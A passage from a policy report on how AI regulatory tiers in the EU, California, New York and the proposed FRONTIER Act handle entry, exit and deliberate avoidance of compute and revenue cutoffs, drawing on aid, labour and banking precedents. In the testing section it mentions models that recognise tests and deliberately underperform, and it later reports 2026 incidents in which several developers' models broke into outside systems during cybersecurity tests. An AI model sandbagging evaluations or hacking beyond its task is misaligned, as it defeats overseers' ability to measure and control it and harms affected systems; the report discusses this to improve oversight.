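| Exit | When the Commission accepts the arguments | January after a year at or below $500 million | First monthly test that the developer fails to meet |

#### The European Union

The EU has the most detailed procedure for challenging a classification. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, lets a developer that passes 10^25 operations argue in its notice that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission expects the developer to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond.

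The developer can't leave the tier by pointing to safeguards it has installed or plans to install. This rule is sensible, because a developer released on those grounds would no longer have a duty to keep the safeguards in place.

Filing a challenge doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. Keeping the duties in force protects the public while a case is pending, but Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a developer with a harmless model could have to meet the full duties for months.

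The Commission can also move a model that is below the threshold into the higher tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

Article 52 offers this reassessment only for models the Commission has designated individually. A model that entered by passing 10^25 operations has no equivalent way to leave the tier later, and its compute total can never fall. Yet the Commission says the capability needed to count as "most advanced" will change over time. An old model could therefore stay in the tier long after others had overtaken it, unless the Commission raised the threshold. That is reasonable if the tier is about hazard, but it fits less well with the Act's focus on the most advanced models.

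According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. For newer models, the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

#### California and New York

Under the two states' calendar-year test, a company whose revenue falls from $520 million to $490 million stops counting as large the next January, with no waiting period and no need to request the change.

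A company with revenue very close to $500 million may not know its tier when the new duties start on January 1, because its accountants won't have finished the previous year's accounts. The World Bank's income groups take effect six months after the end of the year they're based on. Six months is probably too long for AI developers, but a state could start the new duties 60 or 90 days into the year.

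New York would usually learn that a company had become large from its disclosure statement, which a large developer must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A company that believes it isn't large could argue this at the hearing that New York's oversight office must hold before fining it for not filing. But by then it would already be risking $1,000 a day plus the assessments it owed. Letting a company ask in advance for a ruling on whether it is large would be fairer.

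#### The FRONTIER Act

In the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the 90-day preparation period starts when a developer "first qualifies" as large and covers registration as well as the framework and audit. These duties would start no earlier than a year after enactment. A developer that becomes very large gets a similar 90 days to hire an independent verification organization, once such organizations are available.

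If the word "first" is read literally, a developer that leaves a tier and returns years later would get no new 90-day period. It would need a current framework and audit on the day it came back. Congress could give returning developers a shorter period, such as 30 days, since they would have an old framework to build on.

The bill has no exit procedure, but its 36-month test can act as an accidental buffer. Suppose a developer spends $1.1 billion on AI in January 2028 and almost nothing afterwards, while its revenue stays above the minimum. It becomes large on February 1, 2028 and remains large until the end of January 2031, when that spending drops out of the calculation. This works much like a rule that developers enter the tier immediately and leave after three years.

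The effect is weaker for a gradual decline. A developer that has spent $400 million a year for three years has a total of $1.2 billion. If it cuts its spending to $100 million a year, the total falls by $25 million a month, and the developer leaves the tier after nine months.

The lowest tier works differently because it covers anyone that "has trained" a frontier model, so a developer remains a frontier developer unless the Under Secretary raises the compute cutoff. A developer that stops developing AI would have few new duties, since the lowest tier's duties mostly arise from new models and incidents. A higher cutoff would affect only duties arising after it took effect, so a developer would still have to file any report that was already due.

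The bill has a fast appeal process for emergency orders but none for disputes about tiers. A developer that received a provisional order could apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the application. Congress could adapt this for tiers by giving the Under Secretary the same 30 days to rule on a developer's figures. The developer's duties would continue in the meantime, as they do in Europe.

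### Why late entry is costly

Comparing countries with developers suggests that countries need a delay before moving up a tier, while developers need one before moving down. A country that moves up can lose aid or cheap loans, and a delay keeps that from happening too soon. But developers take on safety duties when they move up, so a delay would leave the public without the protection of those duties in the meantime.

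The effect of a delay also depends on growth. A country whose income grows 10% a year would see it rise by a third over a three-year wait. Epoch AI reports that compute for leading training runs grows fivefold a year, which would multiply it by 125 over the same period. A developer that reached the cutoff with a run of 10^26 operations could be training a model with more than 10^28 before its new duties began.

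Moving a developer into a tier too late can also do more harm than moving it too early. A developer that enters early because of a one-off contract pays for duties it may not have needed. But if it enters late, a thief may steal the weights of a dangerous, unaudited model, and duties imposed afterward can't undo the theft.

A developer can enter a tier immediately and still have some duties start later. Incident reporting can begin at once because it takes little preparation, while a framework and an audit need time. Developers could also have to notify the regulator when they reached 80% of a cutoff. With a $500 million cutoff, a company growing 5% a year would give more than four years' warning, and one quadrupling each year would give about two months. Without delaying the change of tier, this notice would provide the early warning that Fantom and Serajuddin wanted from a buffer.

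### What a slow exit costs

A three-year exit rule is hardest on a company in lasting decline. Suppose a developer's revenue falls from $510 million in 2027 to $300 million in 2028, $200 million in 2029 and $120 million in 2030, and the upper tier's duties cost $10 million a year. Under the present state rules, it would count as large only in 2028. If it could leave only after three years below $500 million, it would also count as large in 2029 and 2030, and would pay another $20 million. The duties would take 5% of its revenue in 2029 and more than 8% in 2030.

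The company may still have a dangerous model throughout this period, because falling revenue doesn't make the model less capable. A company short of money might also cut its security staff first. This danger is a reason to keep some duties in place, even though the company's shrinking capacity is a reason to end others.

A legislature could require security measures and controls on internal use for three years, or until the company no longer held the model, but end fees after the company's first year below the cutoff. The regulator could replace the yearly audit with a lighter review at its own expense.

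It would also help to let any developer leave the tier at once if its revenue fell below half the cutoff. The company in the example would then leave in January 2030 instead of January 2031, saving $10 million. A developer whose revenue moved between $490 million and $530 million would still stay in the tier.

Even with these changes, a slow exit makes it more expensive to cross the cutoff briefly. In the earlier example of a company just below $500 million, a contract worth $5 million in profit left the company $5 million worse off after a year of duties. If it had to stay in the tier for three years, it would be $25 million worse off and have a much stronger reason to turn the contract down. A two-year exit period would reduce that penalty.

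## Limiting deliberate avoidance of a cutoff

A company that turns down a contract to keep its revenue under $500 million breaks no law. Another company might accept the contract and report less revenue than it earned. Both can produce bunching, an unusual number of companies just on the favourable side of a cutoff. If companies really are staying small, legislators could make the duties cheaper to meet or phase them in, but if companies are misreporting their revenue, the regulator needs better records.

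### Countries near the IDA guideline

Poor countries have a strong financial reason to stay below the World Bank's income guideline for IDA loans. Galiani, Knack and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Aid on Growth*, studied 35 countries whose incomes rose past that guideline between 1987 and 2010. They compared each country's aid before and after it crossed, adjusting for income, population and changes that affected all the countries at once, and found that IDA aid fell by about 92% as a share of GNI and aid from all donors fell by 59%.

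IDA had supplied only about a tenth of these countries' aid, so most of the fall came from other donors. The African and Asian development banks use the IDA guideline in their own rules, and other donors often treat crossing it as a sign that a country needs less help. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false guideline set at half the real income level, crossing it had no significant effect on aid. Without adjustments, average aid fell much less, from 8.5% of GNI to 7.4%, so the size of the estimated drop depends heavily on the adjustments.

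In *Interactions among donors' aid allocations*, Knack, Xu and Zou recognised that such losses might tempt governments to understate their national income. They looked for bunching just below the guideline and found no evidence of manipulation.

Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, found some signs of deliberate avoidance. They collected early GNI figures from back issues of the printed *World Bank Atlas* and compared them with the heavily revised figures that the Bank now offers for download. The early figures showed a pattern consistent with underreporting, but only among aid-dependent countries, and the revised figures did not show it.

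These results don't necessarily conflict, since a test that used revised figures or combined all countries could miss underreporting by a few. But the evidence for underreporting is suggestive at best, because the result changed somewhat when individual countries were left out. If underreporting did happen, later revisions would not have changed aid that donors had already allocated using the early figures.

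Governments control only part of the World Bank's calculation, but an AI developer usually holds all the records behind its compute and revenue figures. Developers could therefore find it easier to misreport than governments do.

### French companies with 49 employees

French companies take on many new duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council to represent staff and give it a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. They also need a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan.

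*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records covering about 200,000 manufacturing firms to study how companies responded to rules that take effect at 50 employees. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, so researchers can estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rules. Suppose the smooth curve predicts 100 firms with 49 employees and 96 with 50, but the records show 150 and 50. The excess at 49 and the gap at 50 suggest that about 50 firms stayed at 49 employees to avoid the rules.

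The French records showed a spike of this kind at 49 employees, followed by a gap. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the economy the equivalent of 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues recalculated company sizes from payroll records in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies under-reporting their workforce jumped from about 50% to 70% at the cutoff. Careless counting would not explain why companies with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and those with 51 to leave out two, which brought both to exactly 49.

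The deception carried little risk, because the headcount on a tax return did not affect the company's tax bill and an error brought no tax penalty. Payroll declarations were much harder to falsify, because a company could be fined for each wrong or missing line. Yet the tax return headcount was often the only one that unions and employees could look up. The share of companies with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% once that headcount passed 49, so in practice the duty to have a council depended on what the company had declared.

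Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it explained much. They noted that companies near the cutoff also invested more per worker and had their staff work longer hours, as companies would if they were really avoiding new hires. But a false headcount could also produce some of this evidence, because a company with 53 employees that declares 49 appears to invest 8% more per worker than it does. The payroll records are more convincing, and they suggest that the estimated cost of 3.4% of GDP is too high.

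### American banks near $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened US bank regulation after the financial crisis. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016) lists several changes for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, including examinations by the federal consumer finance regulator, limits on card-payment fees and yearly tests of how they would cope with a crisis.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found that banks bunched just below $10 billion and below a second cutoff at $50 billion. The study analysed 19 years of bank reports, according to Columbia Business School.

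Bunching can also arise because managers aim for round numbers, because an unrelated rule starts at the same figure, or by chance. Alvero and colleagues found no bunching at the two cutoffs before the act, and none afterwards at $20 billion or $40 billion, which are equally round numbers. The bunching also shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018. These findings make the regulations by far the most likely cause.

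Banks were avoiding fairly small costs. Alvero and colleagues estimated that the rules starting at $10 billion were equivalent to a 0.41% tax on annual profits, and that those starting at $50 billion added 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total was $4.16 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates were much higher. Legislators should therefore be cautious about AI developers' estimates of the cost of new duties, since developers have the same reason to exaggerate.

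Staying below a cutoff can also harm people outside the company. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the Dodd–Frank cutoffs expanded their lending more slowly. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) found that banks near a $250 million cutoff introduced in 1995 rejected more loan applications in poorer areas, and that other banks did not make up for the lost lending.

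### Why a bunching test would reveal little about AI developers

A regulator could look for training runs clustered just below 10^26 operations, but there are too few developers for a reliable test. Suppose ten developers each have a largest run between half and twice the cutoff, and that without avoidance each run is equally likely to fall on either side. Seven or more of the ten would still fall below the cutoff about 17% of the time by chance.

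To keep the risk of a false alarm under 5%, the regulator would have to wait until at least nine of the ten developers were below the cutoff. If each developer that would have been above the cutoff had a 50% chance of shrinking its run to stay below, the test would detect this avoidance only about 24% of the time. With 1,000 developers, the test would almost always detect it.

Even a clear cluster of training runs just below the cutoff would be hard to interpret. A developer might choose a run just under 10^26 operations because that is what its chips can complete in three months. Several American laws use the same cutoff, so observers couldn't tell which law had caused the cluster. Outsiders' estimates of compute can also be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the cutoff.

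Planning documents would be better evidence of deliberate avoidance than statistics. They could show directly that a developer planned a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations and cut it to 9.8 × 10^25 after its lawyers described the new duties. The regulator would need the power to request these documents from companies that say they are below the cutoff.

### How developers could stay below a cutoff

Brookings reports that some observers expect California's law to encourage companies to stay just under 10^26 operations, or to organise their business to avoid the $500 million revenue cutoff. It gives no example of a company doing either. The table also includes two other methods, inferred from how the laws count compute and revenue.

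| Method | Evidence among AI developers | Similar behaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model | Predicted | Banks near a cutoff grew more slowly |
| Divide the company | Predicted | Some French business groups may have done this |
| Record revenue later | Inferred | None in these studies |
| Build on another developer's model | The practice is documented, but not as a way to avoid a cutoff | None in these studies |

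#### Training a smaller model

A developer that planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could stay below the American cutoff by using about 18% less compute, and the model would probably be only slightly less capable. In California, a small company that did this would avoid only the basic duties, while one with revenue over $500 million would also avoid the additional ones. The incentive to stay below the cutoff is therefore strongest for a large company that doesn't need a leading model.

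A company competing for the lead would lose much more by staying below a compute cutoff. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a developer that stays at 10^26 FLOP for two years will be using one twenty-fifth of the compute of a rival that started at the same level and grew at that rate.

#### Dividing the company

A software company could move its AI laboratory into a separate business with little revenue. Because California counts affiliates' revenue, the company would have to give up control of the laboratory to stay below the cutoff, which is a large sacrifice to avoid an audit or a safety framework. But it might keep much of its influence through supply contracts, and the regulator would then have to decide whether those contracts amounted to control.

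The French evidence suggests that restructuring is a smaller problem than misreporting. Garicano and colleagues found bunching even among standalone companies. When they counted employees by corporate group rather than by company, the break at 50 was less pronounced, which could mean that some groups had divided their staff among subsidiaries.

#### Recording revenue later

Suppose a company has earned $495 million by mid-December and is about to deliver a $10 million software licence. If it delays delivery until January, it stays below California's cutoff and postpones the extra duties by a year. But the $10 million then counts towards the next year's revenue, so a growing company can rarely repeat this.

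The FRONTIER Act's monthly test would make delaying a sale much less useful. If a company's 36-month revenue was about to pass the minimum, postponing a sale by a month would postpone the company's entry by only about a month.

#### Building on another developer's model

A company can also fine-tune an existing model or train on its outputs (distillation), and much of the compute used to train the original model may then not count towards the company's total. Thinking Machines, for example, used a Chinese model to generate training data, though nothing suggests that it wanted to avoid a cutoff. Reusing models saves money, so developers have a reason to do it even without a cutoff.

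A rule based on a developer's motive would therefore miss most of these cases. If the resulting model is dangerous, legislators should change what the law counts or add a test of the model's abilities.

### Rules that make avoidance harder

#### Adding up compute

The FRONTIER Act and California's law both add later training to a model's total, so a developer can't stay below the cutoff by stopping a run at 9 × 10^25 operations and calling the rest fine-tuning. But they count each model separately. If a developer trained one model for science and another for programming, each with 8 × 10^25 operations, neither would be a frontier model, even if the developer offered them as a single product that sends each question to the more suitable model.

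A law could instead add up the compute from all of a developer's training runs over a year, but this would cover some harmless companies. For example, a company that trained twenty small models with 6 × 10^24 operations each would reach a total of 1.2 × 10^26. A narrower rule would combine only models that a developer offers or uses together as one system.

#### Using records from cloud providers

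Cloud providers' records could provide a check on reported training compute, as payroll records did for French headcounts. Suppose a provider rents a developer 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 6.9 × 10^25 operations. If the developer reports training compute of only 2 × 10^25, the regulator can ask how it used the chips the rest of the time.

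Rental records alone don't show what a developer used the chips for, and there may be a legitimate explanation, such as experiments or serving customers. A developer could also divide its work among several providers or use its own data centre. The regulator would then need records from every provider, or evidence of chip purchases and electricity use. Collecting this information would be expensive and would put commercial secrets at risk, so it makes most sense for developers whose reported figures are close to a cutoff.

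#### Auditing companies that say they are below

The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would do little to catch avoidance. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House, doesn't require the audit report to include the developer's compute, revenue or spending. A company that wrongly classed itself below the large tier also wouldn't hire an auditor.

Congress could require every developer above half of any cutoff to file a signed annual statement of its compute, revenue and AI spending. The regulator could then audit a random sample. If ten companies filed and it audited two, each would have a 20% chance of being audited. Filing would add little work, since a developer has to calculate these figures anyway to know its tier.

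#### Penalising false statements

The FRONTIER Act would prohibit a developer from knowingly including false information in a transparency report, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It would also penalise false information in a large developer's disclosure statement. But neither document has to include the figures that determine the developer's tier, and a developer that hid its size might never file the disclosure statement.

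The regulator could still seek penalties for the duties the company had skipped. The penalty for operating without a disclosure statement would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. If the large tier's duties cost $10 million a year, that penalty alone wouldn't deter a company even if it were certain to be caught.

Failing to publish a safety framework could cost a company up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. At the maximum penalty, a company that considered only money would comply if it saw more than about a 3% chance of being caught. If a court imposed a tenth of the maximum, the company would comply only if that chance exceeded 27%. Even with a large penalty, the regulator therefore needs reliable records and audits. A separate penalty for knowingly misstating a tier figure would also spare the regulator from proving each missed duty.

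#### Using smaller steps

In 2019, US regulators replaced the single category for banks above $50 billion with four categories that phased in the rules. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) found that bunching below $50 billion decreased, but banks began to bunch below two of the new cutoffs, at $100 billion and $250 billion. Several banks nevertheless grew past the next cutoff.

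Phased duties would probably have a similar effect on AI developers. But they would not stop a company from underreporting its size to stay below whichever cutoff it is near.

#### Combining several indicators

If a tier requires both high revenue and high spending, a developer can avoid it by keeping just one of them low. A laboratory with $2 billion in AI spending could stay out of the FRONTIER Act's large tier by delaying sales of its models. If either high revenue or high spending were enough to qualify, the laboratory would have to keep both low, which would be much harder for a company trying to grow. Such a test would also cover more companies.

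A regulator can also check one indicator against another, even if only one determines the tier. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. If a developer spent $700 million on chips for final training runs but reported a largest run of 5 × 10^25 operations, the regulator would have reason to ask why. The mismatch would not justify changing the developer's tier automatically, because the developer might have trained many models or paid high prices.

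#### A general anti-avoidance rule

Tax authorities in many countries can disregard some arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. An AI law could similarly let a regulator treat two companies as one if they separated mainly to stay below a cutoff. This would cover arrangements legislators hadn't foreseen, but it would create uncertainty for companies that reorganise for ordinary business reasons. Limiting the rule to separations within a year of reaching 80% of a cutoff would reduce that uncertainty.

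The rule shouldn't apply to a developer that just trains a smaller model. Legislators chose to regulate models above a certain size, so a developer that stays below it has followed the law. If the smaller model is also dangerous, the cutoff is too high.

### Developers that want a higher tier

Some governments want their countries to reach a higher income group because it brings prestige, even if they lose aid. A few AI developers may likewise welcome the label "frontier". According to Brookings, customers and investors may come to look for transparency reports and risk assessments, which would give start-ups a reason to produce them voluntarily. Some venture capital investors already see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow.

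A developer could therefore exaggerate its compute to impress investors. This is less dangerous than hiding a large model, but it would make the tier less informative and could take up the regulator's time. Exaggeration would also make bunching harder to detect. If three developers understated their compute to stay below a cutoff and three others overstated theirs to get above it, the number on each side would not change. Such opposing incentives might also hide underreporting among countries.

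A law could let developers volunteer for a higher tier if they accepted its duties for at least two years and let the regulator check their figures. Without a minimum period, a company could claim the higher tier while raising money and leave it before the first audit.

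## Adding criteria and exceptions where size and risk diverge

A tier can stop covering the danger that legislators had in mind even if every developer reports its figures honestly. The World Bank's low-income group, for example, once contained most of the world's poor people but no longer does. Development agencies have tried several ways of supplementing income as a criterion, and some of these have counterparts in AI law.

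### How poverty moved to middle-income countries

By 2008, most people in extreme poverty lived in middle-income countries. Sumner's *Global Poverty and the New Bottom Billion* attributes this shift to some large countries having moved up an income group.

Suppose low-income countries contain 500 million extremely poor people, 300 million of them in one country. If that country's average income rises by $20 and passes the cutoff, the number of extremely poor people in low-income countries falls by 60%, even if none of the 300 million has gained anything.

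Most of the world's poor people can live in middle-income countries even though poverty is more common in low-income ones. According to Fantom and Serajuddin, 56% of the world's extremely poor lived in lower-middle-income countries in 2012, because those countries had nearly five times as many people as low-income countries.

The World Bank had put all these countries in the right groups. Researchers could see the problem only because household surveys measure poverty separately from national income.

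AI tiers could fail in a similar way, although dangerous abilities would probably spread down to smaller developers as training became cheaper. Suppose four developers have models that could help someone make a weapon, and all four are in the top tier. Two years later, twelve developers have such models, but only the original four are in the top tier. A regulator who checked every developer's compute and revenue would find no mistakes in the tier assignments. To notice the change, the regulator would have to test a sample of models from every tier.

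### The UN's three criteria

The United Nations created its category of least developed countries (LDCs) in 1971 for poor countries that also face severe structural obstacles to development. The current thresholds come from the United Nations' *Least Developed Countries Category*. This report calculates the entry scores for the two indices from the exit scores given there and the 10% margins between entry and exit.

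| Criterion | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| GNI per capita, three-year average | Below $1,088 | $1,306 or more |
| Human assets index (health and education) | 60 or less | 66 or more |
| Economic and environmental vulnerability index | About 36 or more | 32 or less |

The two indices combine six and eight indicators respectively, according to UN DESA's *2024 Country Snapshots* (2025). The UN Committee for Development Policy (2025) bases the income criterion on the World Bank's low-income cutoff.

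To enter, a country must meet all three criteria and agree to join. To leave, it must pass two of the three exit thresholds at two reviews in a row, held three years apart. It can also qualify to leave on income alone if its income reaches $3,918, three times the usual exit threshold.

These rules treat current members more generously than applicants. A country with an income of $1,500 per person, poor schools and frequent cyclones can't enter the category because its income is too high, but an identical country already in it would stay because it has passed only one exit threshold.

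Strict entry makes sense for a category that brings trade benefits and aid, but easy entry would be safer for a tier that imposes safety duties. A developer could enter the tier by meeting any one of several hazard criteria and leave only after falling below all of them. A laboratory with little compute and a small budget would then enter if tests showed that its model was dangerous.

Extra criteria haven't kept politics out of the UN's decisions about when countries leave the least developed country (LDC) category. According to The Daily Star's *LDC graduation*, Bangladesh had passed all three thresholds for leaving by a wide margin and had a very low risk of falling back. In October 2026, the General Assembly nevertheless postponed its exit by three years, to November 2029. Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) reports that Nepal also received three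 more years, and that both countries would have lost duty-free access to the European market. Laos left on schedule (WTO, 2026).

The Daily Star reported that the expert committee had recommended the 2029 date, but The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) quoted the committee's assessment as favouring "a shorter extension". The quotation is better evidence, and it suggests that the General Assembly gave Bangladesh more time than the committee thought wise. If an AI law lets officials postpone a developer's duties, it should limit the delay and require the officials to publish their reasons.

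### The small-island exception

The World Bank made a simpler exception for small islands. Some had incomes above the cutoff for cheap loans from the International Development Association (IDA) but couldn't safely take on ordinary debt. In 1985, the Bank's board let these islands keep borrowing from IDA because they were exposed to economic shocks, far from major markets and expensive to supply with roads and power. The islands pay no interest on these loans and have 40 years to repay them.

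The exception first covered six countries and later covered twelve more. By November 2023, only St. Kitts and Nevis had left, according to the World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review* (2023). Income per person in the other 17 ranged from $1,610 in Comoros to $11,160 in St. Lucia, which is more than eight times the IDA cutoff of $1,315.

An exception for islands excluded similar countries on the mainland. Belize and Suriname asked for access to IDA, and supporters of such requests pointed out that these countries were poorer than many islands already receiving IDA loans. The World Bank has since extended the exception to small states that aren't islands.

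The exception costs IDA little because the states it covers are small. Center for Global Development's *The World Bank’s IDA Is a Vital Lifeline for Pacific Islands* reports that these states make up nearly a third of IDA's countries but receive only 3% of its money. An exception for small AI developers could have much larger consequences, since a developer with ten employees might still release a dangerous model to the whole world.

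The Bank's experience also shows that exceptions can last a long time. Its 2023 review proposed charging more for loans to members whose incomes had stayed above a higher limit for two years. An AI law could give each exemption an end date from the start, so that a developer would have to show it still qualified to keep the exemption.

### Problems with a single index

A composite index combines several measures into one score. The UN General Assembly adopted one for countries, the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, in 2024 after decades of lobbying by small island states. It has 13 indicators of exposure to shocks and 13 of weak resilience, according to SDG Action's *Assessing vulnerability to prevent crises*.

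The formula for combining scores can change which country ranks as more vulnerable. Suppose country A scores 80 for exposure and 20 for weak resilience, while country B scores 55 for both. The simple averages are 50 and 55, so B seems more vulnerable. But the UN's index takes the square root of the average of the squared scores, which gives extra weight to high scores and puts A at about 58 and B at 55. freerangestats.info's *The UN's proposed Multidimensional Vulnerability Index* (2023) argues that there is an awkward contradiction between accepting that vulnerability has many dimensions and wanting one number for financing decisions.

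Fantom and Serajuddin list other common criticisms of composite indices, including arbitrary weights, hidden trade-offs between components, and data that cover too few countries or appear too rarely. Established indices can also disagree about the same country. The World Bank used three such indices to decide whether small states were vulnerable enough for the exception, and accepted a high rating on any one of them.

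| Country | Climate Risk Index | UN economic and environmental index | World Risk Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belize | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Eswatini | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Antigua and Barbuda | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Palau | No data | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |

The Center for Global Development found no correlation between the UN's new index and the World Risk Index among small states. It warned that replacing the small-states exception with the new index could cut off some of the poorer small states. The change could also admit countries whose incomes averaged nearly fifteen times the IDA cutoff, or almost $20,000 per person.

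The UN has avoided this problem by limiting how the index can be used. The UN General Assembly's *Multidimensional Vulnerability Index* (2024) makes use of the index voluntary and says that nobody should use it to restrict a developing country's access to aid. It also notes an expert panel's finding that it would be difficult to set a vulnerability cutoff like the income cutoffs.

Hooker's proposed index of AI risks would face the same difficulties. Suppose one model scores 90 out of 100 on a test of how much it helps with biological weapons, and 10 each on tests of hacking and escaping control. Another scores 40 on all three. The averages are about 37 and 40, so the second model looks slightly more dangerous, even though the first is the one that could help cause an epidemic.

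Missing results make this worse. If the first developer never ran the biology test, its model's average would fall to 10. A regulator could treat a missing result as a high score until the developer ran the test. An index might still help officials decide which models to inspect first, but separate limits for each danger are a better basis for legal duties.

### The EU's power to designate a model

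Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission must first judge that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models the Act already treats as high-impact.

European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, and Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider. The first criteria appear in Prighter's *Annex XIII* and the rest in the online text of the EU AI Act:

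- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
- test results, autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools
- reach among businesses, with a high market impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users.

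The annex doesn't assign weights to its criteria, so the Commission can focus on one serious danger instead of averaging it with less serious factors. That is an advantage over an index, but it makes decisions harder for developers to predict. The Commission could help by publishing a few worked examples in advance and explaining its reasons in each case.

The first three criteria overlap, so a small but dangerous model would look unimportant on all three. The two criteria on users are also unreliable, because a harmless translation model could easily have 10,000 business customers, while an open-weight model might have few registered users because people run it on their own computers. So test results would usually be the strongest evidence for designating a small model.

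The Commission can update the criteria without a new law, so it could add specific dangers such as help with making pathogens. But the equivalence requirement would remain, so a model with a dangerous ability that was no longer advanced would still be hard to designate.

To use this power, the Commission also has to know about the model. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

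Staff may be the tighter limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. If each assessment took four people three months, the unit could complete 36 a year if its staff did nothing else. It would also have to monitor the models already above the threshold, so it could examine only a few smaller ones.

### Duties triggered by capability tests

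A law could impose duties when testing shows that a model has dangerous capabilities, instead of relying on compute or revenue. The EU AI Act already allows this in principle, because its legal criterion is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. California requires large developers to set their own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, but these thresholds don't bring any new developers into the tier.

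The hardest part of testing is getting a result that officials can trust. A model that solves a hacking task in 10% of attempts would probably fail a single trial. But if each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Tests should therefore allow as many attempts and tools as a determined attacker would have.

Refusals can also hide an ability. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons would score badly even if it had the knowledge to answer them. Once the weights are public, others can cheaply remove that training, so testers need a version that doesn't refuse. They also need to check whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does worse on them.

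Even a fairly good test makes mistakes. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It finds 8 dangerous models, misses 2 and wrongly flags 19. These errors would be acceptable if a positive result led to a closer examination, but expensive if it led straight to a yearly audit. To learn the error rates, the regulator would have to try the test on models whose abilities it already understood.

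The developer shouldn't be the only tester, because a poor score would save it money. Government staff or an independent laboratory could repeat the most important tests, and do so again after major changes to the model. Nobody can test every model on the internet, so they would also need to decide which models to test, for example by looking at compute or at whether a model was trained on dangerous subject matter.

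Testing can cause harm. Several of the incidents disclosed in 2026 happened while developers were testing their models' hacking abilities. A law requiring small laboratories to run the same tests might cause more break-ins unless it also gave them access to secure facilities.

### Exempting universities

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities from the large-developer category to the extent that they were doing academic research. The EU AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

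These exemptions resemble the original exception for islands, because they use an easily recognised group as a proxy for something else. University status is some evidence that a developer is less able to pay for audits, though some universities are very rich. It is little evidence of lower hazard, because a thief can do as much harm with a model stolen from a university as with the same model stolen from a company.

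A good exemption would free universities from fees and audits but still require them to report incidents and maintain basic security. It would end when the university sold the model or published its weights, because other people could then use the model for anything. The law would also need a rule for joint projects, or a company could avoid the fees and audits by paying for the computing power and having a university train the model.

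Few universities can afford a run of 10^26 operations, so exempting them at that level gives up little oversight and helps almost nobody. The exemption would matter much more if legislators adopted a low cutoff for biology models or a capability trigger, because academic laboratories build many specialised models.

### Checking the tiers against cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

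The table compares these developers with Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3, and the non-profit Arc Institute, which released Evo 2 in February 2025. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that works with DNA sequences. The entries for the four large companies assume that each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Developer or model | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
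|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Large | Very large | Systemic risk |
| Anthropic | Large | Very large | Systemic risk |
| Google | Large | Very large | Systemic risk |
| Meta | Large | Very large | Systemic risk |
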